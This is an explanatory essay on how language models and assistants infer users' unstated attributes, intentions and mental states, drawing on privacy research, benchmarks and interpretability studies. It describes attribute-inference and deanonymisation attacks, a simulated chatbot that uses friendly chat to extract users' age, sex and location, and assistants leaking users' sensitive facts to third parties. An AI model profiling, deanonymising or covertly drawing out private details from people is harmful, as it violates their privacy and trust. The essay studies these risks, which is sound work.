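# Privacy risks of AI systems that infer users' intentions and thoughts accurately

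## What it means to infer a person's intentions and thoughts

AI systems can draw conclusions about people that those people never stated, which privacy researchers call inferences. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model.) A chatbot may be able to estimate someone's income from her questions about holidays, or guess her medical history from a few questions about a medicine. The older worry about personal data was that information people had handed over would leak. An inference is new information that the person often doesn't know exists and may discover only when somebody acts on it.

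Suppose Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email asking her manager for sick leave. She doesn't say what her job is, how she gets on with her manager, or what is wrong with her. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can make a plausible guess at all three because its training text contains a great deal about offices, managers and illness. The example comes from *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a study that showed 18 ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats.

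In a fuller version of the case, the user mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send the client handoff tonight. Software can turn those remarks into records that she wants help with a sick-leave note, has offered to finish some work, and has a fever that has come back. From these records it then infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill (with a stated confidence of 78%) and, largely because she said "again", that she may have an ongoing health problem.

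### Memory and inference

The system extracts facts that Alice stated, and if it keeps them for later conversations, they become what chatbot companies call memory. It also makes inferences, which are claims she didn't make but that it reasons to from those facts. Monteiro and colleagues describe the process as two hops, from messages to facts and from facts to conclusions. Rewording a memory doesn't turn it into an inference, so "has a recurring fever" is still a memory even though Alice never used the word "recurring".

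Inferring something a user hasn't said requires knowledge from outside the conversation. Suppose a user mentions being a software engineer at Google. A model may conclude that this person earns between $180,000 and $250,000, because large technology firms tend to pay that. The estimate is based on the group, so it will be right for many such engineers but wrong for one who works two days a week, and the message doesn't show which kind of engineer the user is. Monteiro and colleagues describe this in terms of information theory, saying that the input and the inferred attribute share little mutual information and that outside knowledge makes up the difference. This is slightly imprecise, since a message that helps to predict a salary does carry information about it. Even so, deleting sensitive words won't prevent inferences from messages that contain none.

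Earlier privacy research often uses "inference" more broadly, counting a model as having inferred a writer's age even when the writer stated it. This can raise accuracy figures, because finding a stated fact is much easier than deducing an unstated one.

In products that people use, memory and inference are hard to tell apart. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT stores about its users, gives the example of an entry recording that someone "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The entry would look the same whether the user had typed that she was afraid of failing, which would make it a memory, or the system had inferred it from several conversations about job offers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% came from a direct user command. The system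 made the rest on its own, although OpenAI's help page at the time told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

### Attributes and mental states

Alice's job is an attribute, a fairly lasting fact about her, like her age, her religion or a chronic illness. Her worry about the client this morning is a mental state, which may be gone by Thursday. Most commercial personalisation has used past purchases, browsing and demographics to predict attributes and long-term preferences. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee et al., 2026) contrasts this with systems that would detect passing states, such as frustration with the AI itself, hesitation over a purchase, or an intention to give up on a task.

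Inferences about mental states are harder to check than inferences about facts such as salary. A payslip can confirm or refute an inferred salary, but the evidence for what a person felt or intended is mostly their own word, and they may not be sure themselves. Mental states also change, so inferences about them can quickly become outdated. A system that stores "feels under pressure at work" in its user model (the stored set of facts and inferences it holds about one person) records a feeling that may have lasted only a morning as if it were a lasting trait.

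Psychologists call the ability to infer another's mental states from observable cues theory of mind. The term dates from the 1970s, and the best-known test of it uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves; Ann moves it to a box; Sally comes back. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has understood that Sally can believe something false. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, collected 220 such tests from 830 studies and sorted them into seven categories, which Wang and colleagues then borrowed for AI. Applied to Alice, the seven look like this:

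- **Intentions:** whether she means to rest today or to work from bed.
- **Desires:** what she would like, which may be a day off without having to explain herself.
- **Beliefs:** what she takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, for instance that her manager will resent the absence.
- **Knowledge:** what she is aware of. She may not know how much sick leave she has left.
- **Emotions:** guilt, worry, perhaps relief.
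- **Perspectives:** how things look from where each person stands. Alice can see the thermometer and her manager can't. (Beaudoin and colleagues call this category "percepts".)
- **Non-literal meaning:** sarcasm, jokes and white lies. In one scenario that Wang and colleagues wrote, a tired man types "Kill me now!!" after a long day and his chatbot calls the emergency services.

Researchers have studied these mental states very unevenly. About three quarters of the studies that Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed tested beliefs, and only about 4% tested intentions. AI researchers later gave language models similar tests, including false-belief stories. Critics objected that short invented stories about third parties provide little evidence about social reasoning in real encounters. The objection seems fair here, because passing a false-belief test doesn't show that a model can infer what a real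 person is planning.

Beaudoin and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They separate theory of mind from classifying emotional cues, such as a frown or a tone of voice, and from reading a situation, as when people in black at a cemetery suggest a funeral and therefore sadness. By that standard, a guess that someone with a fever and a waiting client feels under pressure might not count, because it's close to the cemetery case. Some scholars doubt that people understand each other by inference at all in everyday life, and think they do it through direct perception and interaction. The broad sense is the useful one for privacy, because Alice has the same reason to care about the system's conclusion however the system reached it.

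### Contextual integrity

The whole purpose of Alice's email is to tell her manager that she's ill, so if something is wrong with a chatbot's conclusion about her health, it can't simply be that health is secret. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity deals with cases like this. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, school, work or friendship. For example, patients can tell doctors things that they don't tell employers without losing privacy.

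Five parameters describe a flow: the type of information, its sender, its subject, its recipient, and the "transmission principle", Nissenbaum's term for the condition of transmission, such as consent, confidentiality, legal duty or sale. Here they are for the email and two other flows that could follow from it.

| Parameter | Alice emails her manager | Alice asks the chatbot for help | The provider sells an inference |
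| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information type | She is ill and needs the day off | The fever, the client handoff, a rough draft | Possible ongoing health problem |
| Sender | Alice | Alice | The chatbot's provider |
| Subject | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Recipient | Her manager | The chatbot's provider | An advertiser |
| Condition of transmission | An employee reports an absence | For help with this email | Payment |

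The sale is hypothetical, but most people would probably see at once that it differs from the rest, and the difference appears in four of the table's five rows. An inference that stays with the provider is harder to describe, because the provider drew it from the facts Alice sent rather than receiving it from anyone.

Leaving out any parameter makes the analysis inconclusive, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, insist. "May this system share health information?" has no answer until somebody names the recipient and the terms. They reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models and found that eight had quietly swapped it for another idea of privacy, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or complying with a statute. Their complaint reaches the sick-leave example too. The software of Monteiro and colleagues gave the inference about work pressure a sensitivity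 score of 84%, after prompting a model to consider the information type, the social context, what the user would expect and the possible harm. No recipient appears on that list. (Monteiro and colleagues used the scores only to choose which inferences people should review, and they don't present them as a true measure of privacy.)

For Nissenbaum, a breach of a norm creates a presumption against the new flow of information, and one then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. A writing aid that remarked on Alice's repeated fevers and suggested a doctor would be stepping outside its usual role, but the remark might still be justified after that weighing. Nissenbaum has also warmed to a colleague's proposal to add a further parameter, how the recipient uses the information. Its absence from the original five seems a real gap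 for inferences, because a provider can use a guess about stress to write a gentler draft or to time an advertisement better without the guess ever leaving its servers.

Nissenbaum rejects companies' argument that a firm may infer whatever it likes from data it lawfully holds, and that the rules for the data also cover the inferences. This is a version of the objection that nobody does wrong by thinking, since Alice's manager will also read the email and draw conclusions from it. Nissenbaum argues that each type of information has its own norms, however a recipient obtains it. If Facebook may properly learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then inferring it from a network of friends breaks the same rule. A company that may hold people's weight and exercise records doesn't gain a right to predictions of heart disease, which people expect medical confidentiality to cover.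 She thinks harmless-looking data might even deserve tighter rules once people learn what they reveal.

This argument is persuasive where a settled norm already covers the conclusion, such as a diagnosis. It helps less with a conclusion like "feels guilty about taking leave", because apart from ordinary tact there's no clear rule about who may know that. Nissenbaum concedes that the argument is even more limited for raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, which have no evident meaning and therefore no norms attached to them.

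Developers used to build each system for one setting, which determined the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single general-purpose chatbot now handles everything from grammar to medical and legal questions. Alice's request belongs to work, health and writing help at once, and the theory doesn't say which of these settings should govern what the provider may conclude.

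### Why people want this ability and fear it

The inference that Alice is under pressure could embarrass her, but it could also help her. For example, a chatbot that made this inference might suggest deleting her offer to work tonight. Proactive assistants act or make suggestions based on inferred needs, before anyone asks. Their developers want them to make such inferences so that users don't have to explain their circumstances in every prompt.

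Wang and colleagues ran design sessions with 26 people who build AI products in the United States, who expressed both interest and unease. In one scenario, an assistant plans a trip for three friends. Two agree to the plan, Lily says nothing, and the assistant books everything. To improve the assistant, participants proposed giving it Lily's facial expressions, her medical information, and her photos and private messages about the destination. One pair noticed that if the assistant inferred that Lily was in pain and changed the plan, it couldn't tell her friends why without exposing her, so it would have to give a false reason. Another participant found it "scary" that Lily had no apparent way to tell the system when to stop. The participants were professionals imagining future products and had been told to ignore practical constraints, so the sessions are poor evidence of what users feel,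 but better evidence of how much data a good guess about someone's state of mind might require.

Some of the fear is about how a system's conclusions about a person will be used or shared. OpenAI has introduced advertisements that draw on the content of conversations, and assistants increasingly pass tasks to other companies' tools. People also fear for their mental privacy, which is a person's claim to keep thoughts and feelings from being known without consent. A system could violate mental privacy even if it never shared what it inferred.

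Technical research has mostly studied privacy problems other than inference. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 92% dealt with models that memorise their training data or with direct exposure of chats, and the remaining 8% covered inference and two other topics. The paper's inference category mainly describes a malicious user who gives a model someone else's data, whereas Alice's chatbot would be drawing conclusions about its own user while helping her with ordinary requests.

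Alice's case leaves three questions open. The first is how accurately a model can infer attributes and mental states from ordinary evidence alone. The second is when people mind such inferences. A correct guess about Alice's health might bother her more than a silly, incorrect one. The third is which limits people would accept, given that every limit makes the system less helpful. Alice might be glad to have a chatbot act on a guess about her stress for one email, and still object to finding that guess in a profile a year later.

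## How language models infer what a person has not said

Someone who asks a chatbot to find a hotel room with a small fridge may want the fridge for a toddler's milk. If the same person has also asked how much sugar is in a breakfast buffet and whether needles can go in hand luggage, diabetes becomes a reasonable guess, although none of the messages mentions it.

### How weak cues add up

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which each cue should shift a guess. Its simplest form uses odds:

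> odds after the cues = odds before the cues × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

The odds before considering any cues come from the base rate, the share of people in general who have the condition. A cue with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 5 is five times as common among people with the condition as among people without it.

Suppose that 2% of users have some health condition, so that the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Three cues turn up in a user's messages, with likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 3. (All of these are invented numbers.)

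| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate only | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| First cue (ratio 5) | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| First and second cues (ratio 4) | 20 to 49 | 29% |
| All three cues (ratio 3) | 60 to 49 | 55% |

Suppose 200 of 10,000 users have the condition. Half of them produce the first cue, 40% the second and 30% the third, while each cue appears in 10% of the other users. About 12 people with the condition then produce all three cues, as do about 10 of the 9,800 people without it. Someone who produces all three is therefore slightly more likely than not to have the condition, even though the strongest cue alone raises the probability only to 9%.

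If the user deletes the message with the strongest cue, the other two still give odds of 12 to 49, or about 20%, which is ten times the base rate.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the cues are independent, both among people who have the condition and among people who don't. Real cues often overlap. For example, a request for a fridge and a question about cool bags may both come from a single medicine that has to stay cold, and counting them as separate evidence would make the guess too confident. Overlap also makes deleting a cue less useful, because the remaining cue can support the same guess. The calculation shows what a well-judged guess would look like. A language model doesn't carry it out when it answers, and its guesses can be worse, for example if it neglects the base rate.

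*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how deleting posts from people's histories affects what a model infers about them. Its system, built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, shows which posts led to each inference. For one invented user, the system inferred a low income from scattered remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life. Deleting those posts changed the guess to a medium income, while deleting the same number of random posts did not change it.

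Even if a person deletes the posts that a system cites as evidence for a correct guess about them, the system can often make the same guess from the rest of their history. Khan and colleagues took 30 real Reddit users and 30 synthetic ones whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, deleted every post it had cited, and ran it again. It still got 73% of the inferences right for real users and 66% for synthetic ones. When they deleted random posts instead, it got 88% and 81% right, so part of the drop probably comes from rerunning the system rather than from losing evidence. For the real users, the cited posts typically made up only about 3% of the history.

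### How often the guesses are right

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, give a formal statement of what someone who wants to profile people is trying to do. A person has written some texts, and has k attributes whose true values are y₁ to yₖ. A model reads the texts and returns the guesses ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. The profiler picks the model and the instructions that

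> maximise E[ (1/k) × Σⱼ 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) ]

Here 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) equals 1 when guess number j is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the sum runs over all k attributes, and E is the average over people. In words, the profiler wants the largest average share of correct guesses. (Yan and colleagues use the number of correct guesses instead of the share, which comes to the same thing when k is fixed.)

This objective gives full credit for guesses that anyone could make from the base rate alone. It also assumes that every attribute has a true value and that somebody knows it. Both points affect how to interpret the accuracy figures in this field.

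Most later work builds on *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled them by hand with as many of eight attributes as they could infer: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. This took about 112 hours. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could use search engines for the hardest cases. Nine language models then guessed the same attributes from the comments alone.

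GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time, and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). Its 86% on location is perhaps the most impressive figure, because it had to name a place without a list of options. In one example, based on the real data, a user complains about a junction where he always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. One cue can be enough if it is rare everywhere else. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models need about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human investigators would. These savings may matter more than the accuracy, since a stranger could always have read someone's old posts, but few would have taken the time.

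The 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, because the labellers' conclusions were treated as the correct answers. If a user had lied about his age, the labellers and the model could both have believed him, and the test would have counted the model's wrong answer as correct. People also tend to discuss personal matters on the forums used, and about a quarter of the labels were in the easiest class, where the comments often nearly stated the attribute. On the five attributes for which Staab and colleagues report accuracy by difficulty, GPT-4's accuracy fell less than one might expect, from 85% for the easiest labels to 69% for the hardest, though very few labels were in the hardest class.

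*Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on about 300 words of essay text from the dating site OkCupid and compared its guesses with facts the writers had entered in their profiles. The model guessed gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer (the base rate). For college education, the figures were 79% and 56%. For sexual orientation, the model did much worse than the base rate, scoring 67% against 93%, so an accuracy figure for an uncommon attribute means little without the base rate.

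Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that uses friendly conversation to find out its user's age, sex and place of residence. The simulated users were other copies of GPT-4, instructed to reveal nothing. The chatbot was right 59% of the time overall, and 68% of the time about sex, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simulation shows that the approach can work, but it didn't test how well it works on people.

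### Newer models

Larger models generally infer personal attributes more accurately than smaller ones from the same family. In the test by Staab and colleagues, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern within families, but it did not hold between them. Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat the larger Qwen3 from Alibaba.

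Khan and colleagues reran the 2023 method with GPT-4o on 208 real Reddit users, after removing comments a filter had flagged as openly disclosing age or sex. GPT-4o scored about 92% on those two attributes. The labels came from tags users had attached to their own names, which are better than a stranger's judgement. However, the scoring accepted any age range that contained the right age. The result is good evidence that the earlier findings don't depend on people stating the answer.

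Accuracy in ordinary chats varies a great deal with the attribute being inferred. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), inferences by GPT-5.2 Thinking earned high scores in 90% of cases for the languages a person uses, 80% for their interests, 67% for where they live and 45% for their family. This is probably because people reveal their languages and interests whenever they use a chatbot, while many requests have nothing to do with their family.

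*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that the model itself leaves behind. Five current models acted as personal assistants for invented users. The assistant's records about each user pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble, and the assistant had to answer routine messages about hotels, flights and dinners. The results counted only bookings that did not require the assistant to act on that fact. A second model, playing a curious recipient, read only the exchange and guessed what the user might be keeping private.

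In a study by Huang and colleagues, AI assistants revealed sensitive facts about users by trying to accommodate their needs. They asked for low-sodium food for a user with high blood pressure, fully cooked food and an aisle seat for a pregnant user, and blackout curtains for a user with insomnia. When told to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the recipient's first guess was still right in 21% of cases. The rate was 15% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and 13% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without the instruction, the rates for the five models ranged from 17% to 60%. Chance doesn't explain these rates, because the researchers subtracted the correct guesses that the recipient made when the assistant knew nothing sensitive. They counted a case if any one of five replies gave the fact away, so the risk from a single email is lower than the rates suggest. Machines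 wrote all the replies, so the study doesn't show how often real people drop the same hints.

Enough weak cues can identify one person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with film ratings that Netflix had released without names. An AI agent received plain instructions and a few of one customer's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that customer among 1,000. Given only two ratings, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one running on Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older algorithm that specialists had designed for this task. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability of identifying the customer from 1 in 1,000 to 79% takes a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 4,000, which here came from two films, two scores and two approximate dates.

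The same researchers gave a web-searching agent 40 old AOL search histories, chosen because they contained repeated searches about the same places, jobs or hobbies. The agent identified ten of the people, and the researchers could confirm each one from public records. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to every search in it about illness, debt or divorce.

Language models can also infer who wrote a text from its style. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts, and even from things she wrote at school. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150 words were enough, though the model couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their own names. These are anecdotes about professional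 writers, but systematic studies have found similar abilities. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can link pseudonymous accounts at scale and outperform older methods, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that a single text can be enough to identify its author.

Models also draw conclusions about users that go beyond the evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, for this problem, and warns that a model's own check on its inferences can mislead. Benchmarks such as that of Staab and colleagues do not reveal the problem, because they only cover attributes for which a human had already found evidence. A chatbot is not limited to those attributes, and may infer someone's income when the conversation offers no basis for it.

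### What a chat model represents about its user

The tests described so far involved asking a model to guess. A chatbot may also form an estimate of its user without being asked, and the estimate can affect its answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They call what they found a "user model", but unlike the user models that companies store, it exists only in the model's internal calculations while it processes a conversation.

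A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations. In this model the list has 5,120 entries. Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models write thousands of them, with invented users of a set age, gender, education or social status. On the activations from these conversations they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers:

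> p = σ(x · θ)

The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. One probe, for instance, gives the probability that the user is an older adult, and another the probability that the user went to college. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training. Because a probe is so simple, this accuracy suggests that the activations already contain the information in an accessible form.

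A model might represent a user's age without using it to answer. To test whether such representations affect answers, Chen and colleagues changed them while the model was responding. They left the user's question unchanged and added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of the model's layers, which pushed its estimate of the user towards, for example, high or low social status. They did this for 30 questions per attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched two answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the unaltered model offered both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set its hidden estimate of the user's social status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

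*What gives you away* used the same kind of probe to find out which features of a message shift these estimates. It tested a small Llama model on 520 pairs of messages, each pair made to differ in one respect. Adding an emoji flipped the gender estimate in 15% of cases, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the estimate of education, while typos and missing capitals lowered it. Switching between American and British spelling did almost nothing. Three other models showed much the same pattern.

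These are shifts in an estimate that could itself be badly wrong. The gender probe gave a 94% probability of male for a neutral question, and adding "as a mum of three" only lowered it to about 50%. Readers suspected a fault in the probe, which is possible, but the model also leaned towards male when asked directly, though less strongly. Errors like these can still affect the answer a user gets. In one example, a user asked for tips on staying calm during turbulence. Adding an emoji moved the estimate to female, and the answer became more about anxiety and reassurance. That change of tone disappeared when the author kept the emoji but pushed the estimate back to male.

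Chen and colleagues used their probes to build a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the current estimate for each of the four attributes with a percentage, and users could "pin" an attribute to correct it and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried the system while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Eight participants were surprised that the estimates existed or were so accurate.

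The participants' surprise reflects their expectations more than the model's ability. All 19 had degrees, nearly all were under 35, and 11 were women. By a rough count, a dashboard that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time. The model's estimates were less accurate for women (59%, averaged over all turns) than for men (70%). One woman said she felt "a little offended" at not being understood.

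Participants liked having the dashboard, and on average rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7. However, five found it uncomfortable to see inferences about themselves, and seven worried about privacy, some of them about targeted advertising. One woman, expressing a common view, said that if the estimate was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it". Participants also used the controls to investigate how the estimates affected the answers. When one man planning a ten-day holiday in the Maldives set his social status to low, he got an eight-day plan. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Most participants were students or researchers with a technical background, so other users might be less keen to experiment, or more upset by a label such as "low" status.

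### People who guard their data

*The Neighborhood* (Yu, Símon and Wilson, 2026) tested a version of the idea that careful users can avoid such inferences by sharing little. It involved 262 paid participants recruited through the research platform Prolific. They thought they were trying out a new social network, but all the other members were bots. They made a profile, spent at least five minutes posting, commenting and liking, and answered questions, including how protective they were of their personal information. They learned only afterwards that GPT-4o could produce a report on what their activity revealed. The study produced 218 reports.

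Most participants had called themselves "very protective", and only about 2% said they weren't protective at all. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model could still use the activity of people who guard their data to profile them with high accuracy. When they compared the reports with the details people had given to Prolific, the model was right about gender 78% of the time and age 43% of the time.

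The figure for gender is well above chance, as the group was split almost evenly. The figure for age is less impressive. If Yu and colleagues used the same five age bands as in their pilot test, always answering "27 to 45" would have been right for about half the participants. Some people had also typed their region into their profile, so it didn't have to be inferred, while others had deliberately entered false details. People may also be less guarded on an unfamiliar website with no friends or employer on it. The study makes a good case that calling oneself protective offers little protection, but five minutes of activity didn't reveal everything about these people.

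People may be unable to tell which remarks are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. That also makes it hard for them to rewrite a text to block an inference.

### From attributes to states of mind

*Language Models Model Us* tested demographic facts because datasets exist that pair people's writing with their age or gender. It describes beliefs, personality and trust as more important but harder to measure. The difficulty is establishing y, the true value in the formal statement above, because the only source for a mental state may be the person's own report.

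Personality is lasting, and psychologists measure it with standard questionnaires, most often for the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models read what a person said and rate each trait from 1 to 5, so the ratings could be compared with questionnaire scores. Yu and colleagues instead asked participants how well the description of their personality fitted. Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy, because people readily accept vague and mildly flattering descriptions of themselves, as horoscopes show.

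Mood is even harder to infer. *What gives you away* also describes a probe trained to detect it, which only partly separated the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. The probe might classify someone as sad because she asks for help with a eulogy for a neighbour she hardly knew. A system that stored this result would attribute the topic's mood to her.

Intentions can sometimes be easy to infer. A user who asks how much notice she must give, and then how to word a resignation letter, probably means to leave her job. The probability can be calculated in the same way as for a health condition, with each question as a cue and the share of users who are about to resign as the base rate. Some people who ask these questions don't plan to resign, such as managers, novelists or people having a bad week. None of the accuracy figures above is for intentions, so GPT-4's 85.5%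 accuracy on attributes should not be assumed to apply to them.

Researchers have tested language models' theory of mind at length, mainly with stories like the one about Sally's marble, and the results conflict. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites both *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* and *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks*. Higher-order tasks concern beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ann thinks that Sally thinks. Both titles could be true, because a model may pass a famous test through familiarity with it and fail when a detail changes. For example, if Ann's box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she comes back and go straight to the box. A model trained on hundreds of versions of the original story may still answer "the basket", because that is how the story normally ends.

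A 2024 position paper cited in *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) calls the existing benchmarks "broken" in its title. A common complaint is that their stories are static and artificial. A test story has to include every fact the reader needs, and its author decides the right answer. Real users leave out most of the facts, and they change their minds as they talk, sometimes because of what the chatbot has just said.

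Newer tests are meant to address parts of this. *CoMMET* (2026) covers the same seven kinds of mental state that Beaudoin and colleagues listed, adds moral reasoning, and uses pictures and stories that unfold over several rounds of questions. In one story, a boy called Leo sees a blue robot and changes his mind about what he wants, so a model has to update its answer. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can bring about a belief in someone else by planning and acting, and *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) uses live interactions to test whether better theory of mind helps the people involved. These tests are closer to what a chatbot does, although Leo is still a fictional character whose author knows what he wants.

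The dispute is less decisive for privacy than it seems. A model that fails the story with the glass box could still correctly infer what the woman with the resignation letter intends, because it need only recognize a common pattern, without any subtle reasoning about beliefs. A better test of an inferred intention is whether the person acts on it, in her case by handing in her notice. Outside researchers can rarely observe this, but a company often could if its assistant stayed with the same user for months and perhaps also had access to her phone and calendar.

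## How assistants build a lasting model of their user

An assistant that someone uses for months can store its conclusions about them, compare those conclusions with what the person does next, and correct them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a working design for this, called a general user model. Earlier user models, such as a music app's model of a person's taste, mostly covered a single application. The general user model learns from anything that appears on the person's computer, and other applications can query it.

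### From a screenshot to a suggestion

A general user model is a collection of short statements in ordinary English, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. While Omar Shaikh was writing the paper, his own model included statements that he was working on the section about user models (0.8) and struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5). The system produces and maintains these statements in five steps.

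The system starts by taking a screenshot whenever the user types or uses the mouse. A model that can process images then describes what changed on the screen and what the user did. The system can also use other kinds of data. When Shaikh added his step counts and weight-training logs, it inferred that he was putting his paper deadline ahead of exercise (0.6).

The next step is an audit, based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, that is meant to keep out anything the user wouldn't want the system to have. A language model looks up what the system already holds about the user's habits and then answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing something new, what type of data it is, whom it concerns, who receives it, and whether the system should get it. The audit therefore considers the recipient, which Monteiro and colleagues left out of their sensitivity scores. In the paper's example,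 a professor enters his banking password. The system has already stored that he is careful with passwords and discusses money only with his spouse, so it blocks the observation. However, this protection depends partly on what the system has already learned about his marriage.

If an observation passes the audit, a language model writes out its reasoning, then a proposed statement about the user, then its confidence in that statement. It might infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). The second statement is a guess because nobody has mentioned a suit. Each statement keeps a link to the observations behind it. A link that the user can see is called an evidence trace.

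The system then retrieves earlier statements on the same subject. It ranks them by the words they share with the new one and reduces the weight of old ones:

> adjusted relevance = relevance × e^(−2 × α × age in days)

A language model sets α, the rate at which a statement's weight decays. After a day, a statement keeps 82% of its weight if α is 0.1 and 14% if α is 1. A statement that someone is eating ice cream should therefore drop out of use sooner than a statement that he is a PhD student.

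Finally, the system revises its stored statements about the user. In the paper's example, it has recorded that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing (confidence 6 out of 10) and then records that he sent some to a colleague during a meeting (also 6). It merges the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. It's odd that the merged statement gets a higher confidence than either original, since it makes a broader claim about his attention and habits, although two observations do make an interest in ice cream more certain. Statements whose confidence falls to zero remain stored, although searches normally skip them.

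Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on top of the model, uses these statements to offer help. After a friend's wedding invitation appeared on Shaikh's screen, the system concluded that he was probably going to a wedding in Chicago (0.8). Gumbo retrieved two related statements, that he owned no suitable formal clothes (0.6) and that he had to budget (0.5), and estimated whether a suggestion would be worth the interruption. It then searched for a cheap place to rent a suit and showed him the results. It doesn't take steps it can't undo, such as ordering the suit.

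If the three statements were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 24%. Acting on them was still reasonable because an unnecessary list of suit shops does almost no harm, but they would be much weaker grounds for turning down a loan.

### How accurate the statements are

Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the last 200 emails of 18 people, most of them from an academic institution, with a median age of 26. Each person judged ten statements from the full system, spread across confidence levels. On average 76% of the statements were accurate, and all those with the highest confidence were accurate. A version without retrieval was about as accurate (73%), as was one without retrieval or revision (74%), so these two steps mainly improved the confidence figures.

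The researchers measured those figures with the Brier score:

> Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the person judged the statement true and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. Shaikh and colleagues call this well calibrated, but giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18.

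In a second test, five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances, let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The system was underconfident, as statements were true more often than it estimated. Underconfidence is fairly safe in an assistant that might otherwise act too boldly, but it is less reassuring for privacy because a statement given low confidence may well be right. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that uncomfortably accurate statements often had lower confidence.

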